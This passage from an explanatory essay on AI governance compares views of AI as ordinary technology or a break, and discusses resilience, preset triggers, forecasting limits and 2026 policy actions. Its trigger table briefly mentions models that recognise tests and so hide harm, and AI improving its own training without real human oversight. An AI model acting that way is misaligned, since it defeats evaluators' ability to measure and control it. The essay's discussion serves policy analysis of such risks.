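However, the authors have changed their position on recursive self-improvement. In their September 2025 guide, they said that their thesis held even if AI began to improve itself, and that researchers were nowhere close to achieving this. They conceded only in a footnote that self-improvement would make them more likely to be wrong. In July 2026, Narayanan made the thesis conditional, telling machine-learning researchers that the framework is correct "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, such as one caused by self-improvement. By November, measuring progress towards self-improvement was the first item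 on STABL's research agenda. The founders still doubt that self-improvement is near, because agents do much worse on open-ended research than on tasks that a computer can check.

Their attitude to bottlenecks has also shifted in emphasis. In the earlier essay, slow adoption was often a sign of sensible caution and gave people time to keep AI under control. Kapoor and colleagues now complain of resistance to driverless cars that are safer than human drivers, and of bans on legal advice from AI. Both attitudes are reasonable, but they are in tension: if slow steps give people chances to intervene, speeding them up removes some of those chances. A shorter drug trial brings a cure to patients sooner but leaves less time to notice a rare side effect. The founders need a way to tell whether a bottleneck protects people or merely delays them, and the answer will differ between industries.

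People who expect a practical break could accept much of the chart. In "AI 2027", bottlenecks limit how far AI coders can speed up research. Its authors think AI's potential is enormous, and they signed a statement saying that industries will hand over tasks slowly until they trust the systems. They would object to being placed at the top left if that implied they had ignored bottlenecks, because they think AI will eventually become capable enough to overcome them.

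The chart has no good place for that view, because it treats potential and bottlenecks as separate matters. Suppose a new drug takes twelve years, four for research and eight for trials and approval. If AI made research instantaneous, the drug would still take eight years. If the same AI could also simulate the human body well enough for regulators to accept two years of trials, the drug would take two. The bottleneck depends on how capable AI is only in the second case. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about which case is more common, and drawing the axes separately doesn't settle that. STABL's founders also hope to shorten the eight years, but they expect people to do it by reforming institutions. Determinists expect capable AI to do it more or less regardless of what the people running those institutions want.

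The chart is also unfair to some of the AI industry's critics. Kapoor and colleagues put people who want to slow AI development in the same corner as the chief executives, reasoning that both groups focus mainly on capabilities. But a person can want slower development precisely because institutions adapt slowly. If a legislature needs six years to respond to a new ability and developers produce one every six months, slower development is one way to close the gap. That person takes the bottlenecks as seriously as STABL's founders do but draws a different conclusion about policy.

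Neither axis measures what matters to people who believe in a relational or conceptual break. Rees could agree with all four of STABL's theses and still believe that AI marks a conceptual break. People's relationships with AI can also change without any organisation changing how it works, as when a teenager confides in a chatbot.

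## Choosing rules while the question is open

Legislators have to decide how to regulate AI before anyone knows whether it will remain an ordinary tool or become an actor with power of its own. They can't simply compromise between the two views, because some measures that help in one case do harm in the other. Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute gives open models as an example. If AI is ordinary, letting anyone download a capable model keeps a few companies from gaining too much power and gives defenders good tools. If superintelligence is possible, the same policy might put it beyond anyone's control. Licensing only a handful of developers would make a superintelligence easier to monitor but would also concentrate power in those companies.

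### Three marks of an extraordinary intervention

Thompson thinks the risks of AI justify extraordinary measures. In their May 2026 reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan define the term. A government's intervention is more extraordinary the more of these marks it has:

1. It is precautionary, meaning that it restricts an activity because of harm that people expect, not harm that has happened.
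2. It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product criminals misuse.
3. It bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

None of these marks rules a measure out, but each means the measure needs a stronger justification, especially if a less restrictive one would also work. Prosecuting a hacker who used AI has none of them. In June 2026, the American government used export controls to end public access to Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable, a measure that seems to have had all three.

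Some of Kapoor and Narayanan's own recommendations have one or two of these marks. A law requiring suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders would be precautionary and would burden companies that had done nothing wrong. Few people would object, because screening costs very little compared with an epidemic. The marks therefore indicate how much justification a policy needs, but people still have to weigh its benefits against its burdens.

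### The case against restricting models

Kapoor and Narayanan compare AI with nuclear weapons, which governments have tried to keep scarce. A bomb depends on enriched uranium, which is so hard to produce that inspectors can monitor the sites that make it. Even so, limiting the spread of these weapons took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. AI depends on no such material. Its core techniques are public, and Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that openly available models are at most a few months behind the best closed ones.

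Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium, since only a few firms can make them and developers need thousands of them to train a leading model. Controls on chip exports can slow a rival country down. But they can't stop anyone from copying a model whose weights are already public, and a criminal can use a copy without having to train a model.

A few months' delay can still be valuable if defenders use it to repair their systems. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this, and they regard voluntary testing before release as a mild measure that could help. But they oppose making the scarcity of dangerous abilities the main defence. To keep such an ability scarce for years, a government would have to restrict open models, then public access to closed ones, and perhaps eventually what researchers may publish. They expect these powers to become permanent, because other technologies with dangerous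 uses will follow AI. They ask supporters of restriction to say in advance where the restrictions would stop.

The history of encryption supports part of this argument. In the 1990s the American government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed that products include a back door for the police, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Protesters printed encryption code on T-shirts. Courts and the executive branch eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption went on to make online shopping and banking possible, benefits that officials had badly underestimated. But the government gave up these powers, which counts against the idea that such powers only grow.

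Encryption is also an easier case than AI. It mainly protects its users. It helped criminals hide but gave them few new ways to attack anyone, whereas an AI model that finds security flaws helps both attackers and defenders.

Congress restricted bomb-making instructions without banning them. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a bill by Senator Dianne Feinstein would have made any distribution of them on the internet a crime. The version that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. Kapoor and Narayanan want to treat AI similarly, by acting against people who misuse it and leaving the information available.

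### Harm that nobody can undo

The main argument for stricter measures is that a government can repeal a rule but can't reverse some harms. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, calls such harms "one-way doors". Examples are unaligned autonomous agents and a pathogen designed with AI. Makrehchi thinks familiar tools such as audits and liability suit most uses of AI, but recommends separate precautions for extreme cases, including staged release, kill switches and international coordination.

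Restrictions can also do permanent harm. In *Radical Optionality*, the legal scholars Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that excessive regulation of nuclear power probably cost hundreds of thousands of lives, because countries burned coal and other polluting fuels instead. They add that regulations are harder to change than people expect. They also answer the argument that even a tiny chance of extinction outweighs any finite benefit. They say AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so its possible benefits may be just as great as its risks. This reply works against a total ban on AI but is less convincing against a delay of a few months, which would postpone most of the benefits without giving them up.

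Another argument for restriction is that the alternatives may never materialise. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, but they explain why governments neglect it. It requires legislators to find the money, many agencies to cooperate, and thousands of hospitals and schools to act. A president can restrict an AI company with a single order, and the burden falls on a company that people already blame. Governments have also long spent too little on preventing pandemics. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that governments should get better at ordinary policymaking. Someone who doubts that this will happen soon could reasonably prefer an imperfect restriction to a good programme that nobody funds.

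### Resilience in practice

To make society more resilient to cyberattacks, Kapoor and Narayanan want experts to use AI to attack the systems of schools, hospitals and power grids, with permission, so that their operators can fix the weaknesses. They also want rewards for reporting flaws to cover more than technology companies' products. Against biological attacks, they propose screening DNA orders, tracking access to dangerous materials, and asking trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help. The experts' successes would reveal gaps in the other safeguards.

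These measures would be useful even if AI progress stopped tomorrow, since criminals and terrorists existed before AI. For this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor call most resilience measures "no regret" policies. Others include protecting a free press, hiring technical experts in government, building early warning systems and protecting whistleblowers. They acknowledge that promoting open models and dividing oversight among many regulators could backfire, because these policies would help if AI is an ordinary technology but might make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing these policies cautiously and being ready to change course.

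Resilience also depends on diversity. In the 2000s, worms spread easily because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows and shared its flaws. If strict licensing left only two or three AI models on the market, one flaw could affect every hospital and bank that relied on them.

However, resilience works better for some harms than for others. A software company can repair a flaw and send the repair to millions of computers within days, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer. A single screening failure could cause enormous damage, so the case for also restricting what models reveal is stronger in biology than in computer security.

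### Building the capacity to regulate

Winter and Bullock propose that governments mostly avoid restricting AI for now but spend heavily on the ability to restrict it well later. They call this radical optionality because it keeps as many options open as possible. Their case depends on four assumptions: that AI as transformative as the industrial revolution may arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be like, that it will need some government oversight because of its military uses, and that building the necessary institutions takes years. If all four are true, a government that waits until the danger is obvious will start building those institutions too late.

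Most of Winter and Bullock's proposals concern information. Companies would publish some facts about their models and report more sensitive ones to a government agency, and independent auditors would check both. An earlier American proposal of this kind would have required about five companies to email the government every few months. Winter and Bullock also want to protect employees who report serious dangers even when no one has broken the law, and to recruit private experts whom the government could call on in an emergency.

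They also recommend rules that take effect only if a specified event occurs, and definitions that an agency can update. California's failed bill SB 1047, for example, would have covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. A few months after legislators passed it in 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. The legislature would have needed a new bill to cover such models, whereas an agency could have changed the definition much faster.

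"Radical" refers to the spending. Winter and Bullock think governments should be willing to spend almost unlimited money, since even a 5 percent chance of improving such an important transition would justify the cost. But that argument would justify almost any programme with a small chance of helping, and the same money could pay for better defences in hospitals. They are more persuasive when they make the more modest claim that Britain's AI Security Institute has roughly ten times the funding of its American counterpart, and that even a tenfold increase in the American budget would be tiny beside what companies spend on AI.

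One objection is that a government with more power to regulate will be tempted to use it. Winter and Bullock reply that testing models and hiring experts give officials little power to abuse, and they deliberately leave out wider emergency powers. Events in 2026 support them. The American government intervened through export controls even though it had little capacity to assess AI. It also decided to keep its standards for vetting models secret, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

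### An illustrative decision

A small example with invented numbers shows how the choice among these policies depends on what people believe. Each number is a loss to society, so lower is better. A policy's regret is its loss minus the loss of the best policy for the situation that occurs.

| Policy | Loss if AI is ordinary | Loss if AI is a break | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law alone | 0 | 100 | 60 |
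| Resilience, with reporting and preset triggers | 5 | 60 | 20 |
| Restricting release | 25 | 40 | 25 |

Let *p* be the probability that AI is a break. The expected loss is 100*p* under existing law, 5 + 55*p* with resilience, and 25 + 15*p* with restriction. Existing law is best if *p* is below 1/9, where 100*p* equals 5 + 55*p*. Resilience is best between 1/9 and 1/2, and restriction is best above 1/2.

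Someone with no idea what *p* is can instead compare each policy's regret, which is how much more it loses than the best policy would have. If AI turns out to be ordinary, restricting release has a regret of 25 and resilience has a regret of 5. If AI is a break, relying on existing law loses 100 when the loss could have been 40, a regret of 60, while resilience has a regret of 20. Resilience therefore has the smallest maximum regret of the three.

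People who consider restriction brittle would dispute that it loses only 40 if AI is a break. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that if a government relies on scarcity, a single breakthrough that makes models cheaper to train could leave society without other defences. Suppose restriction loses 70 instead. It then does worse than resilience whether AI is ordinary (25 against 5) or a break (70 against 60), so resilience is the better choice whatever the probability of a break. Two people can therefore agree on that probability and still disagree about policy, because they disagree about whether restriction works.

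The case for resilience is also fragile, because its loss of 60 assumes that the triggers work. If officials ignored them or they came too late, the loss might be 80. With restriction's loss back at 40, resilience would then be best only for probabilities between 1/5 and 1/3, and restriction would have the smallest maximum regret, 25 compared with 40 for resilience.

### Probabilities as a guide to policy

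Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on probabilities like *p* at all. They argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways. The first is to use records of similar events, as insurers do, but nothing similar to human extinction by AI has happened. The second is to use a physical model, as astronomers do to estimate the risk from asteroids, but nobody has such a model of technology and politics. The third is personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 tournament, after participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 percent or more, while the median among expert forecasters was 0.38 percent.

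A good record on other questions also can't show which forecasters to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never gives a probability below 1 percent. If the two forecast different events, we would need about a hundred million forecasts to be fairly sure of telling them apart with one common scoring rule, and about a trillion with another. If both answered the same questions, about a hundred thousand questions would be enough, but that is still more than anyone is likely to answer.

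*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that stating probabilities makes forecasters accountable and complements other tools, such as scenarios. Accountability works for questions that the next few years will settle, such as whether AI will pass a certain test, but not for extinction. Even so, unreliable probabilities are not a reason to leave AI unrestricted, because without reliable ones nobody can show whether the risk is high or low.

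Narayanan and Kapoor break this tie with the principle that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone who fears a catastrophe can answer that companies also need to justify imposing a risk on everyone else without their consent. Better forecasts would not settle this disagreement, because it is about who bears the burden of proof.

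Narayanan and Kapoor recommend robust policies, which remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. Comparing regrets is a similar approach that requires no probabilities, but it still requires estimates of the losses, which they also consider very uncertain.

### Signs that the rules should change

A government that chooses resilience for now needs to know when to reconsider. The first five rows of the table are tests Makrehchi proposes for whether AI is still developing as earlier technologies did. The last row follows from Kapoor and Narayanan's argument and could justify looser rules.

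| Observation | What it might justify | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| **Forecastability:** simple trends stop predicting AI's performance in many fields | Pausing releases until experts understand why | Growth can be dangerously fast and still follow a smooth trend |
| **Self-improvement:** AI materially improves its own training without human oversight | Limits on using new models for AI research | Staff may approve changes they don't understand, so oversight exists only on paper |
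| **Governance:** harm grows faster than audits, testing and incident reports can reduce it | Stricter controls before release | Better reporting makes harm seem to grow; models that recognise tests make it seem to shrink |
| **Resources:** chips, energy and data stop limiting progress | Direct limits on development | AI could become dangerous while chips are still scarce |
| **Absorption:** AI overwhelms jobs, schools and courts within months | Emergency support and slower deployment | A recession could look similar, and the signal comes late |
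| **Spread:** an open model matches an ability that a government has restricted | Ending the restriction and spending more on defences | Equal test scores may hide a difference in practical skill |

The self-improvement test shows how hard such signs are to read. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. But in August 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor reported early evidence that agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. Both findings can be true. A rule triggered by faster progress with AI's help would already apply, while one triggered by research without people would not. Legislators would have to choose between these meanings of self-improvement in advance, when companies have less to gain from arguing about them.

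A trigger also has to allow for the time a government needs to act. Suppose a dangerous ability doubles every four months and a new rule takes a year to apply. The ability will double three times in that year, so the government must start when the ability is at one eighth of the dangerous level. Many people would call that premature. The main advantage of preset rules is that the government can act later: if the rule already exists and takes effect within a month, it can wait until the ability reaches about 84 percent of the dangerous level.

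Even people who want strict limits disagree about what to measure. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues for capping the computing power companies use for AI research, instead of blocking models whose safeguards are inadequate for their abilities. Lifland thinks the science of risk assessment is so immature that decisions to block a model will inevitably be contested. Inspectors can measure computing power more easily than danger. But as DeepSeek's model showed, developers can learn to build more capable models with less computing power, so any cap would need regular revision.

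### What governments and companies did in 2026

The United States changed course on AI in response to a trigger that nobody had set in advance. President Trump took office promising to free AI from government constraints, but by May 2026 the White House was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the most powerful models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) attributes the change to models that could find security flaws extraordinarily fast, especially Anthropic's Mythos.

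Some of the government's measures were close to what Winter and Bullock recommend. On 5 May its AI testing office signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, companies may provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which lets officials see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. The executive order of 2 June added a voluntary period of up to 30 days for government access. A draft had proposed 90 days, but PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that the president delayed signing after industry objections. Ten days after the order, the government took the much more extraordinary step of using export controls against Anthropic.

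By September the White House had returned to relying on companies' own promises. President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord adds little to existing law, because a company that breaks a voluntary promise may face no penalty.

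The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, from a meeting President Macron hosted on 9 November, goes further towards resilience. According to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories will develop a common framework for evaluating the most capable models, publish non-sensitive findings, and share warnings of serious incidents. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. Developers promised to be able to shut down models they control, including during training and internal use, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate".

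The Dutch government lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories of the Paris Call, while Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak. It contains no shared limits on risk, and companies promised to build an off switch without agreeing when to use it. The Paris Call therefore provides the reporting in the illustrative decision, but not the preset triggers that make resilience a reasonable choice if AI is a break.

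Anthropic imposed a restriction on itself. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow the growth of AI's abilities so that work on preventing harm can keep up. On 30 November he announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks very substantial, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

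The delay was precautionary, but Anthropic bore the cost itself and no government was involved, so it had only one feature of an extraordinary intervention. The delay probably achieved little on its own. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimate that it will postpone dangerous abilities by a median of two to three days, although they think their model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks, and the company can use what it learns to train a better model afterwards.

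Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new leading model for research on AI's abilities. According to Lifland, keeping to this wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, because each model would start helping to build the next one later. He expects the training delay to have a much smaller effect.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes making such measures law. It calls for compulsory risk assessments and testing, independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and a speed limit on self-improvement. The limit would start as a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay full automation of AI research by about two months. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block a dangerous model, under a defined procedure that prevents secret or arbitrary decisions. This would be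 precautionary and would burden developers, but it would need approval from Congress, whereas the measures against Mythos and Fable bypassed normal lawmaking.

Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticises him for asserting this more than arguing for it. Lifland thinks very small risks would require many years of slower progress. By Amodei's estimate, American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so the United States could not slow down for many years without losing its lead. Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown, whereas Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but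 the hotline would not commit either government to slowing down.
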